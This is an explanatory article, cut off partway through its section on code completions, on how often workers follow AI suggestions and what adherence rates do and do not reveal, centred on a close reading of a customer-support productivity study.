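# How often workers follow AI suggestions, and what low adherence says about a tool's value

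## What adherence rates measure and when ignoring a suggestion is right

Many employers now give their staff software that suggests the next step in a piece of work, such as a reply to a customer, the rest of a line of code, a price or a decision on bail. Older systems compute a score or a recommendation from past records. Newer ones use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, to write a new suggestion for each situation. In most cases the worker reads or glances at the suggestion, then decides whether to use it, change it or work without it.

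Workers often ignore most of the suggestions an AI tool gives them. In the best-known workplace study, customer support agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and still got more done with the tool than without it. A manager can't tell from a figure like 38% whether the tool is poor or the staff are stubborn. That depends on which suggestions the workers ignored and what would have happened had they followed them, and the adherence rate measures neither.

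### Counting what workers follow

The *adherence rate* is the share of suggestions shown to a worker that the worker copies or follows closely. Makers of code tools record a narrower measure, the *acceptance rate*, which is the share of suggestions shown that the user accepts, usually with a keystroke. This differs from the share of all code that came from the tool. An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. People mostly use the term for systems that issue a recommendation on every case, such as a risk score or a price.

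The definition of following a suggestion varies from system to system. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Their AI assistant drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Adherence is recorded as complete when the agent sends the draft unchanged, and as partial when the agent copies it into the chat box and edits it before sending. An agent who reads the draft and types out the same thing by hand is not counted as following it, whereas the 38% figure includes such near-copies.

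GitHub counts code from its coding assistant Copilot as accepted when a programmer inserts a block at the cursor, applies it to a file or presses the Copy button, but not when the programmer selects the same block and presses Ctrl+C. It also counts each block that Copilot produces in answer to one request as a separate suggestion, while each click adds one acceptance. A programmer who asks one question, gets three alternative blocks and accepts the best therefore has an acceptance rate of one in three, although no careful programmer would have accepted more than one.

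Some workers also accept suggestions before judging them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers who use Copilot, describes people who do this to see the suggestion with code highlighting or find out where it leads. The acceptance still counts if they then delete the suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore adds another measure, the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. The company had originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

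The adherence rate depends just as much on the denominator, because a tool may generate suggestions that it never shows. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the code editor Cursor decides whether to show a suggestion. In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. A model trained on this reward learns to hold back suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance. Suppose a worker follows 38 of 100 suggestions, and the maker begins to hide 40 of the 62 that the worker would have ignored. The rate rises to 38 out of 60, or 63%, although the worker is following exactly the same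 suggestions as before. Measured against everything the tool generated, the rate is still 38%.

Adherence rates also depend on what is averaged. Ni and colleagues count the chats in which the agent used the assistant, and calculate their share both over all chats and for each agent on each day. Suppose one agent uses a tool in 8 of 10 chats and another in 18 of 90. The average of the two agents' rates is 50%, while the rate over all chats is 26%. Both figures are correct, but comparing one firm's average across agents with another firm's rate over all chats is misleading.

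Laboratory researchers often narrow the denominator further. In most of their experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and the switch fraction is the share in which they change their first answer after seeing the advice. Where the answers are numbers, experimenters can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. For example, someone who forecasts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway to the AI's answer.

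*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It leaves out cases where the two agree, because a worker who would have done the same thing anyway has not relied on the AI. The reliance level can therefore be much lower than the adherence rate. For example, a worker might follow 38 of 100 suggestions but would have written 30 of those 38 without help. If the worker's own idea differed from the AI's in the other 70 cases, the adherence rate is 38% and the reliance level is 8 out of 70, or 11%.

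### Four groups of suggestions

The adherence rate doesn't show whether workers chose well, because it combines the good and bad suggestions they followed. A suggestion is good if following it would improve the result compared with what the worker would have done alone, and bad if it would not. Workers can rightly follow or wrongly ignore a good suggestion, and rightly ignore or wrongly follow a bad one. *Optimal disregard* means ignoring a bad suggestion, and *over-reliance* means following one.

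Much research does not compare the worker's decision with what the worker would have done alone. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, researchers look only at whether the advice and the final decision were correct. Under this view, a person who ends up with the right answer has relied on the AI appropriately, even if they had that answer from the start and the AI added nothing.

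*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that starts from the person's first answer. If that answer was wrong and the AI is right, switching to the AI's answer counts as correct AI reliance, and not switching counts as incorrect self-reliance. If the first answer was right and the AI is wrong, keeping it counts as correct self-reliance, and switching counts as over-reliance. Researchers can then report separately how often people switch when they should and how often they keep their answer when they should.

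Applying the scheme requires knowing a person's first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 collect it by asking for a decision before showing the advice. An employer can hardly do the same, because in a support chat or a code editor the suggestion appears while the worker is still thinking, and nobody learns what the worker would have done without it. Field researchers have to estimate the four groups indirectly, for instance from later outcomes or by comparing workers with and without the tool.

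### What a suggestion is worth

The average value of a suggestion shown to a worker is

V = gG − bL − c

where g is the share of suggestions that the worker rightly follows and b the share that the worker wrongly follows. G is the gain from a right follow and L the loss from a wrong one. The last term, c, is the *checking cost*: the time and attention that go into reading and judging a suggestion, whether or not the worker follows it. The adherence rate is g + b.

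In an invented case, a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 40 are good. Following a good one saves 60 seconds. Following a bad one loses 120, because the worker has to find and undo the mistake. Checking each suggestion takes 5 seconds. Workers A and B both follow 38 suggestions. A follows 35 good ones and 3 bad ones, which gains 2,100 seconds, loses 360 to mistakes and 500 to checking, and so saves 1,240. B follows 15 good ones and 23 bad ones, which gains 900 seconds but loses 2,760 to mistakes and 500 to checking, leaving B 2,360 seconds worse off than with no tool.

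| | Rightly followed | Wrongly followed | Rightly ignored | Wrongly ignored | Adherence rate | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 35 | 3 | 57 | 5 | 38% | 1,240 |
| Worker B | 15 | 23 | 37 | 25 | 38% | −2,360 |
| Follows everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% | −5,300 |
| Follows all the good ones and no others | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 1,900 |

GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* tells customers that a high acceptance rate indicates relevant and useful suggestions. That is a fair inference if programmers judge suggestions well. In the example, though, the highest acceptance rate goes with the largest loss of time. Even a worker who saved the checking time by accepting everything unread would lose 4,800 seconds.

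At a fixed adherence rate, following a good suggestion instead of a bad one saves G + L, which is 180 seconds here. Worker A follows 20 more good suggestions than worker B, which accounts for the whole 3,600-second difference between them.

Guo and colleagues formally separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* from following it on the wrong occasions. To tell them apart, they calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do by following the AI as often as the real person does, but on the best occasions. In the example, an ideal worker would save 1,900 seconds by following all 40 good suggestions, or 1,780 if limited to 38. The reliance loss is therefore 120 seconds for both A and B, while the discrimination loss is 540 seconds for A and 4,140 for B. (Guo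 and colleagues use a less demanding benchmark, in which the ideal decision-maker makes the best use of the available information but does not know for certain which suggestions are good.) Pushing B to follow more suggestions would make matters worse, because at B's present rate of success each suggestion followed loses 49 seconds on average.

A tool can be useful even if its adherence rate is low. A worker who follows only good suggestions breaks even when 60g = 5, an adherence rate of about 8%. If checking took 15 seconds instead of 5, the break-even rate would be 25%.

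The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the benefit of hiding weak suggestions. If the tool withheld 40 of the suggestions that worker A ignores, A's rate would rise from 38% to 63%. A would also spend 200 fewer seconds checking, which would raise the total saving from 1,240 to 1,440 seconds. That improvement is much smaller than the jump in the rate suggests.

The example so far has sorted suggestions with hindsight, but a worker has to decide beforehand. The five seconds spent reading a suggestion are gone either way, so following it is worthwhile on average only if its chance p of being good satisfies 60p > 120(1 − p), or p > 2/3. A worker is therefore right to ignore a suggestion with an even chance of being good, although half of such suggestions will later be counted as wrongly ignored. Any count made with hindsight will record some sensible decisions as errors. Guo and colleagues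 make a similar objection to right-or-wrong scoring, which treats a near coin-toss and an obvious blunder alike.

### What the formula leaves out

G, L and c are averages, and a few large values can dominate them. If an AI medical assistant saves a few seconds on each of a thousand notes, one wrong dose may outweigh all the time saved.

The formula also gives every ignored suggestion the same value, −c, although ignored suggestions can affect workers differently. An agent can discard the wording of a draft and still learn from it that the parcel has already left the warehouse. A worker who has read a good phrase often enough may begin to use it unprompted. In both cases the tool has helped without increasing the number of followed suggestions. An ignored suggestion may also distract. Jackson and colleagues worry that incorrect suggestions disrupt the flow of coding, and the time a programmer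 needs to regain their train of thought adds to the seconds spent reading.

For this reason researchers often prefer to measure the *effect of access*, the change in results from having the tool available, however often workers follow it. Ni and colleagues estimate both this and the effect of use. Alibaba gave the assistant to randomly chosen agents, so they can estimate the effect of access by comparing agents with and without it. To estimate the effect of use, they essentially divide the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. In a made-up example, if access shortens the average chat by 4 seconds and agents use the tool in a fifth of their chats, the estimated saving is 20 seconds per chat in which they use it. This method works only if ignored suggestions have no effect. Ni and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that the suggestions appeared in a separate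 message box and didn't change the ordinary workflow, and they test it on the agents who never used the assistant.

### Why a worker might ignore a suggestion

The simplest explanation for an ignored suggestion is that it was wrong or made no sense at that point in the work. To check, an employer can have experts grade a sample of followed and ignored suggestions without telling them which were followed. If the experts judge most of the ignored suggestions to be bad, workers were usually right to ignore them.

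Expert grading alone will misclassify suggestions that are correct but redundant. An agent who has already typed a greeting doesn't need another, but experts would grade the suggested greeting as good, and the analyst would count it as wrongly ignored. The record of the work helps identify these cases because it shows whether the worker had begun writing the same thing before the suggestion appeared.

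*Private information* is something relevant that the worker knows and the system does not. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looks for it among college advisers at Georgia State University, where software uses administrative records to flag students at risk. In a meeting, an adviser may hear about money trouble or a change of career plan that no record contains. The paper tests whether advisers' choices are still related to students' later grades after holding fixed all the data available to the algorithm. If they are, the advisers may be drawing on information the software lacks.

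Schechtman and colleagues show that passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it, and that observational data alone cannot settle the question. For example, good advice might raise the grades of whoever receives it, which would produce the same pattern even if advisers picked students at random. The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes to find out what the extra information was.

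A worker may also ignore good suggestions because checking them takes too much time or effort. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests that scarce attention explains cases in which professionals override accurate probability scores. Turning a probability into a decision takes effort, and people short of time fall back on rules of thumb. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds that experts need effort to reconcile advice with their own view when the two conflict, so the advice is less worthwhile the more often they end up rejecting it. In the example above, if only 5 suggestions in 100 were good, even a worker with perfect judgement would lose 200 seconds by reading them all. The best policy would be to read none, although the worker would then miss five good suggestions. An experimenter can test this explanation by making checking easier or harder without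 changing the advice. If people follow more of the good suggestions when the text is shorter or fewer customers are waiting, attention was the constraint.

*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used the term for choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model. Earlier writers had suggested, for example, that people want perfect forecasts, feel that algorithms dehumanise, or believe that algorithms cannot account for individual cases. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

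A low adherence rate is weak evidence of aversion, because workers may ignore suggestions for other reasons. Even the distance between a worker's answer and the model's can mislead. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) point out that people who see a model's prediction can sometimes correct it, and they score participants by accuracy to avoid mistaking a useful correction for aversion. A cleaner test gives everyone identical advice but tells some people that it comes from a person and others that it comes from an algorithm. The label changes neither the quality of the advice nor the effort of reading it. Following the advice less when it is labelled as an algorithm's is aversion, and following it more is called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) sets out this contrast.

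Some workers distrust an AI because they underestimate it. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) build a mathematical model in which workers who underrate the AI put too much of their own effort into each project, and workers who overrate it put in too little. Accurate information about the tool's record should correct an underestimate, but it might not change a plain dislike of algorithms. Workers may not get that information on their own, because those who ignore the tool seldom find out what following it would have achieved. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

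A worker can also think a suggestion is good but have a personal reason not to follow it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. An expert who cares about reputation might therefore prefer to decide alone, as might an employee who expects more blame for a mistake made with the tool than without it. Ignoring the suggestion may then make sense for the worker even if it hurts the employer. Personal incentives can also lead workers to rely on the AI too much for the employer's liking. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays to run the AI while the worker decides how much effort to add, and the worker tends to add less than the firm would like. One could test for incentives that discourage following suggestions by changing the bonus scheme, or letting people consult the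 tool in private, and seeing whether they follow the same suggestions more often.

Private information and aversion are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both lead a confident professional to override the recommendation, and interviews won't separate them because people who distrust a system tend to complain that it lacks context, which is often also the reason given by people with private information. Overrides should on average turn out better than the recommendation would have only if they rest on private information. But in many jobs this can't be checked, because nobody observes what would have happened if the worker had followed the recommendation.

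## Customer support agents who followed 38% of suggestions

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, although agents on average followed only 38% of its suggestions. The paper went through several versions before a journal published it in 2025, and people still sometimes quote the first draft, from April 2023, which reported a 14% increase and 5,179 agents.

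### The firm and its tool

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. The paper calls it only the "data firm", though a prompt in the appendix mentions Intuit's customer support team. Customers write in about payroll, taxes, bank transfers or trouble logging in, and agents answer by text chat. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. A chat lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Whichever agent was free took the next customer, so agents faced broadly similar problems.

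Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats per hour and the share of problems resolved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. Agents therefore had a good reason to use suggestions they thought would save time.

A separate AI firm built the tool on GPT-3, a language model much weaker than those available in 2026. The AI firm trained it on past support chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It also trained the tool to favour empathetic replies and relevant technical documents. During a chat, the tool showed the agent suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to the company's technical documentation. The customer saw only what the agent chose to send.

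### Estimating the effect of access

After a small pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session. The AI firm had only two trainers, both with other duties, and the company had paid for a limited number of users. Managers also tried to split each team across different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. As a result, colleagues doing the same job got the tool at different times, and many never got it. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had access in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

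This staggered rollout allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to estimate the effect of access with the equation

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. The term αᵢ is the agent's usual performance, δₜ is the effect of anything that affected everyone in that month, such as the tax season, and Xᵢₜ accounts for the agent's months of experience. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β is the effect of access to the tool. Suppose agents who have just received the tool go from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour, while similar agents without it go from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The first group improved by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour.

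A simple comparison of agents with and without the tool would have exaggerated its benefits. Agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never received it solved 1.7, but the first group had already been solving 2.0 before the tool arrived. Controlling only for month and location gives an estimated effect of 0.47 problems an hour. The estimate falls to 0.37 when agents are compared with their own earlier performance, and to 0.30 when their experience is also taken into account. That is a 15% improvement on the 1.97 problems an hour that agents averaged before they got the tool.

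Most of the improvement came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour. Shorter chats alone would not explain an increase that large, which suggests that agents were also handling more customers at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

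The main weakness of this design is that managers chose who would get the tool and when. If they chose agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. To reduce this bias, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date a team's first member got access to predict when each of the others would. The estimated effect rose to 0.55 problems an hour. Several newer statistical methods for staggered rollouts gave results between 0.22 and 0.58, or 11% to 29% of the starting level. The pilot, in which the company chose about half of some 50 agents at random, should have given the cleanest estimate, but the researchers did not know which agents were in its control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who received the tool with other agents who did not yet have it, and found an effect of 0.20. Access helped in all these estimates, but the size of the effect is less certain than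 the single figure of 15% suggests.

The average also combines large gains for some agents with little or none for others. The least skilled fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour, an increase of 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The skill measure combines speed, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. Agents in their first month on the job gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

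Besides changing productivity, access to the tool made customers' messages friendlier and reduced their requests to speak to a manager by almost a quarter. New agents also became less likely to leave, but this evidence is weaker because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

### What the 38% counts

The AI firm counted a suggestion as followed when an agent copied the proposed text or typed something very similar. The paper does not say how similar the text had to be.

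Counting near-copies as adherence can overstate or understate how much agents use the tool. An agent who always greets customers with "Happy to help" counts as following a suggestion to say so, even without looking at it. The model learned mainly from the best agents' chats, so those agents may have matched its suggestions by writing as they always had. Agents who pick up a phrase from the tool and later type it from memory also count as following, so their adherence rate can rise as they come to need the tool less. But an agent who opens a suggested document and explains the solution in their own words has used the tool without matching any suggested text.

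The 38% rate excludes messages for which the tool made no suggestion. The tool made none when it had too little training data on a topic, and in normal operation 30% to 40% of chats contained no suggestions. If all chats were equally long, a third had no suggestions, and the rest had exactly one per message, agents who followed 38% of suggestions would be using the tool for only about 25% of their messages.

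The paper's example of the tool shows two suggested replies at once, a greeting and a message about what the customer can expect. An agent could use both of these, but when two suggestions are alternatives, using one means ignoring the other. The paper does not explain how the AI firm counted such cases.

The 38% is also an average of each agent's monthly rate, weighted by the logarithm of the number of suggestions the agent received that month. An agent who received 1,000 suggestions therefore counts only one and a half times as much as one who received 100. The share of all suggestions that agents followed could be higher or lower than 38%.

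The 38% figure is better to quote than the 35% that some readers may have seen. In a version dated 7 November 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the average as 35% in the introduction to their analysis of adherence and as 38% on the next page. They kept only the 38% in a revision eleven days later, and the abstract of that revision is almost word for word the one they published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

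### Differences between agents and changes over time

A quarter of the monthly adherence rates were below 23%, and another quarter were above 50%. The spread was about as wide within teams as across the whole company, so differences between managers or offices cannot explain most of it. Differences between customers cannot either, because the company assigned chats by availability. Much of the variation must come from what individual agents knew, how they liked to write or how much they trusted the tool.

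At first, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions, while those with less than three months followed 37%. That fits the idea that people who know the work need less advice, though the gap is small compared with the differences within a single team. Agents of different skill levels followed suggestions at similar rates, which is surprising if skilled agents ignore suggestions because they know better. The way the AI firm counted near-copies may hide a difference, because the best agents were more likely to write what the tool would have suggested.

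Over the next five months, adherence rose in every experience group and at every skill level. It rose faster among experienced agents, who by the fifth month followed about as many suggestions as newcomers did. The rise also appears when comparing the same agents over time, so it did not come only from sceptical agents leaving the company.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided agents into thirds by their adherence in the first month. The highest third began just above 50% and stayed there. The lowest third began below 20%, and by month five their rate had grown by more than 50%. The 7 November version puts the resulting rate at "just over half of the time", but a rate of just under 20% that grows by half reaches only about 30%. The later revision drops those words.

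Part of the apparent catching up may be regression to the mean. An agent who by chance gets unsuitable suggestions in the first month lands in the lowest third, and will probably follow more the next month without having changed at all. Likewise, agents who land in the highest third after a lucky month should fall back. If everyone is also gradually following more suggestions, the two effects add up in the lowest third and cancel out in the highest, which matches the data. The general rise in adherence is well supported, but it is less clear that the early sceptics changed their minds more than anyone else.

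### Productivity gains by adherence

Agents who followed more suggestions gained more from the tool. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their adherence in the first month and estimated the effect of access to the tool on each group.

| Adherence in the first month | Extra problems solved per hour | As a percentage of 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.21 | 11% |
| Second fifth | 0.23 | 12% |
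| Middle fifth | 0.29 | 15% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.31 | 16% |
| Highest fifth | 0.43 | 22% |

The paper describes these gains as 10% for the lowest fifth and "close to 25 percent" for the highest. The second figure looks high, because a 25% gain would mean the highest fifth started at about 1.73 problems an hour rather than the overall average of 1.97.

The gains also rose more slowly than adherence. In the first month, the highest third of agents followed more than two and a half times as many suggestions as the lowest third, and the gap between the highest and lowest fifths must have been wider. Yet the highest fifth gained only about twice as much as the lowest fifth.

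Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their results are consistent with the idea that following suggestions makes agents more productive, but they also consider other explanations. One is selection, in which agents who follow more suggestions do better for some unrelated reason. The equation compares each agent with their own earlier performance, so a constant difference in ability cannot produce the pattern, though a difference in how quickly agents were improving could. Some of the difference between the fifths may also reflect how many new agents each contained, because newcomers followed more suggestions and gained far more from the tool.

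The other possibility is selection on gains, which means that agents follow more suggestions because they find them more useful. An agent who has never handled a bank transfer may find most of the advice about it helpful, while a colleague who has handled hundreds may find little of it helpful. Both are choosing sensibly, and ordering the second to follow as many suggestions as the first would achieve nothing, because the extra ones would tell that agent nothing new. A manager who sees the table and sets a minimum adherence rate would be assuming that this explanation is wrong.

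To test these alternatives, the researchers looked at what agents did later. They argue that if low adherers had been right to ignore most suggestions, those agents would have kept ignoring them. Instead, the low adherers began to follow more suggestions, as people would if they had underestimated the tool and then discovered its value.

The argument has some force, but adherence could have risen for other reasons. Agents may have become quicker at spotting useful suggestions, which made checking them worthwhile more often. They may have picked up the tool's phrases and begun to type them unprompted. They may have wanted to save effort or meet a target for chats per hour. The AI firm also updated the model with new data, up to once a month, but there is little sign that it became more helpful. Agents who got access later, and so started with a newer version, had similar first-month gains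 to those of earlier users. Under most of these explanations, an agent could have been right to ignore suggestions in the first month and to follow more of them in the fifth.

Changes over time therefore cannot show how much an agent would gain by following one more suggestion. To measure this, a firm could give every agent the tool and encourage a random half to follow its suggestions more often. If those agents became more productive than the others, that would be strong evidence that following suggestions raises productivity.

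### When the tool stopped working

Technical outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, let the researchers test whether agents had learned anything from the tool. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer at the AI firm ran a test that crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped to almost 100%. If agents had only been copying suggestions, their chats should have returned to their old length during outages.

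When the tool was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter soon after an agent got access and stayed that way. During outages, they were still 15% to 25% shorter than before the agent had the tool. The improvement during outages was small within about a month of the agent getting access, and larger after three months. It also seemed to depend on adherence. The third of agents who had followed the most suggestions in their first month remained faster without the tool, while the third who had followed the fewest showed no improvement during outages, even after having access for a long time.

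Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learn by trying suggestions and seeing how customers respond. An agent who never tries a more enthusiastic tone or recaps the conversation does not find out that customers like it. If they are right, the adherence rate misses part of the benefit of following a suggestion, because agents keep using what they learned even in chats where the tool offers no suggestions.

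The detailed estimates are much less consistent than this account suggests. Outages were rare, and the estimated effect during them ranges from chats 0.8 minutes longer than before adoption to chats 8.7 minutes shorter. The effect does not grow steadily with exposure. The improvement is 8.5 minutes in the seventh period after adoption but only 2.0 in the twelfth, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is also odd that agents would improve more with the tool broken than with it working. An outage does save the time agents spend reading suggestions, but a more likely reason is that customers brought different problems during outages, as the paper acknowledges.

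Comparing high and low adherers is difficult, partly because high adherers' chats were already getting shorter before they received the tool. Their chats were 4.1 minutes longer six periods before adoption than just before it, and 0.7 minutes longer two periods before. Some of their later speed might therefore have come without any AI. The data for low adherers are thinner, and the estimates range from 9.4 minutes longer to 8.9 minutes shorter, so the study could have missed a modest amount of learning. The outages are better evidence that high adherers kept some of their gains than that low adherers learned nothing.

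### Why agents who ignored most suggestions still gained

The fifth of agents who followed suggestions least often still solved about 10% more problems per hour with the tool, despite ignoring the great majority of its suggestions. If the outage results are right, they must have benefited from the tool while it was running, rather than from lasting skills they had learned from it.

Going from 1.97 to 2.18 solved problems an hour saved the agents only about three minutes of work per problem. In a 40-minute chat spent mostly on finding the cause of the problem, a single good suggestion could save that much. An agent who ignores ten suggested polite phrases and follows the one suggestion that identifies the fault has used the tool well, despite a low adherence rate.

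Agents who followed few suggestions may also have used the tool in ways that the adherence rate doesn't measure. For example, they may have opened its links to technical documents, which would save them from searching for the answer to an unfamiliar problem while the customer waited. They may also have learned from replies they didn't copy. The AI firm could have tested this by recording which links agents opened and how long suggestions stayed on their screens.

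How the researchers grouped agents may also explain some of the gain. They sorted agents by adherence in the first month only, but measured productivity over all the months that followed. By then many agents in the lowest fifth were following more suggestions, so their 10% gain is partly the result of higher adherence than they showed in the first month.

Finally, some of the gain may not have come from the suggestions. Everyone who received the tool had also spent three hours with a trainer who had worked in customer support. And if managers did choose agents who were about to improve, the estimate would be too high in every fifth, including the lowest. The analysis based on team dates makes such selection less likely, since it produced a larger effect, but it cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

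The study doesn't show how much each of these contributed. I think agents followed a few valuable suggestions and used others without copying them, which would best explain the length of the chats, but the data cannot confirm this.

### Whether agents ignored the right suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that ignoring suggestions "may be appropriate", because the AI may be wrong or its advice irrelevant, and they note that the rate is similar to published rates for GitHub's Copilot. They did not have anyone grade the ignored suggestions, so nobody can say how many of the remaining 62% agents were right to ignore.

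There is indirect evidence that many suggestions were correct but unnecessary. Half of all chats concerned payroll and taxes or access to an account, and the tool shortened these chats by about 10%. The reduction was 14% for moderately rare problems and 11% for the rarest. With a problem's overall frequency held constant, the tool shortened chats by 10% on the problems an agent had met most often and by about 15% on those the agent had met least. Even a new agent can reset a password, so a perfect suggestion about passwords helps little. If agents mainly ignored this kind of advice, they lost almost nothing. The paper does not break down adherence by topic, so it doesn't show whether they did.

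The most skilled fifth of agents became no more productive with the tool, and both the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Yet highly skilled agents increased their adherence over time as quickly as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have relied on the tool too much. A top agent who sees an adequate reply may send it instead of taking the time to write a better one.

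Top agents might accept suggestions instead of writing their own answers because bonuses rewarded the number of chats handled per hour, and these agents did handle slightly more. This could harm the company later, because the AI firm trained its model on the best agents' conversations. If those agents stop writing their own answers, the model has fewer good examples to learn from, especially for new problems. The researchers found no sign that the model was getting worse during the study.

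The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it may appear. The paper does not show that quality fell most among the top agents who followed the most suggestions. Across all agents, those who followed more suggestions, if anything, solved slightly more problems and had slightly higher customer satisfaction, though these estimates are noisy. The top agents might instead have been distracted by suggestions they ignored, a possibility the paper also raises.

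Chance could also explain part of the decline. The researchers ranked agents partly on recent resolution rates and customer satisfaction, so some of those in the top fifth had probably had a few good months and would have slipped back anyway. The researchers checked for this by plotting problems solved per hour and found no such pattern. That is reassuring about productivity, but it doesn't test the two quality scores, which are the measures that fell.

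### Later customer support deployments

The closest comparison is the field experiment at Alibaba by Ni and colleagues, where agents were also free to ignore the AI assistant's drafts and some who had access never used it. But the Alibaba agents who got the assistant were randomly chosen, whereas managers at the American company chose who would get the tool and when. The Alibaba estimates are therefore less likely to reflect improvements that the chosen agents would have made anyway.

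Alibaba's agents also did different work. They handled refunds, returns and late deliveries in short chats, often several at a time, and followed fairly standard procedures. The assistant drafted text only in the opening stage of a chat. Access to it made chats faster and raised customer ratings, but had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained the most, as they did at the American software company.

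The top fifth of agents at Alibaba also did worse with the assistant. Their customer ratings fell, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, because these agents used the assistant less than their colleagues, followed it less closely and were more sceptical of it in a survey. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routines. After using it, top agents spent more time away from that customer's chat and took longer to reply. The same could have happened at the American company, where agents also handled several chats at once. A fall in quality among the best workers is therefore poor evidence that they follow too many suggestions, even when their adherence is rising.

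Agents at the American company who followed relatively few suggestions still improved, so ignored suggestions may have some effect. Ni and colleagues assume they have none when estimating the effect of using suggestions. If agents can benefit from suggestions they read but do not copy, their estimate attributes too much of the improvement to the chats in which agents used a draft.

In some newer systems, the AI handles some requests itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 workers and about 681,000 chats. The AI could resolve certain standard requests by itself, and workers could intervene. Chats became shorter, but customers gave considerably lower ratings to the chats that the system classified as suitable for AI. The adherence rate has no direct equivalent in such a system, because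 the AI acts unless a person steps in. An evaluation would instead have to measure how often workers intervene and whether customers are better off when they do.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents a system in which support agents assess the AI's suggestions. The agent sees two possible replies and records which is better, whether they adopted it, whether the AI had drawn on relevant knowledge and what information was missing. A human expert and a second AI check these judgements against the conversation, and the developers use them to train the model further. With these records, a company could tell whether an agent rejected a wrong answer or a good one, which it could not tell from the AI firm's count of copied and near-copied text.

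## Programmers and code completions

Programmers accept about 30% of the code completions they see, somewhat less than the 38% of suggestions that support agents followed. Code editors log each completion and what the programmer does with it, so toolmakers have far more data on acceptance than most employers have on adherence. But the acceptance rate is easy to misread, because toolmakers can raise it without improving the suggestions and people often confuse it with the share of code that AI writes.

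### What happens to a completion

When a programmer pauses while typing, the editor can send the code around the cursor to a language model. The model's continuation then appears in grey after the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing.

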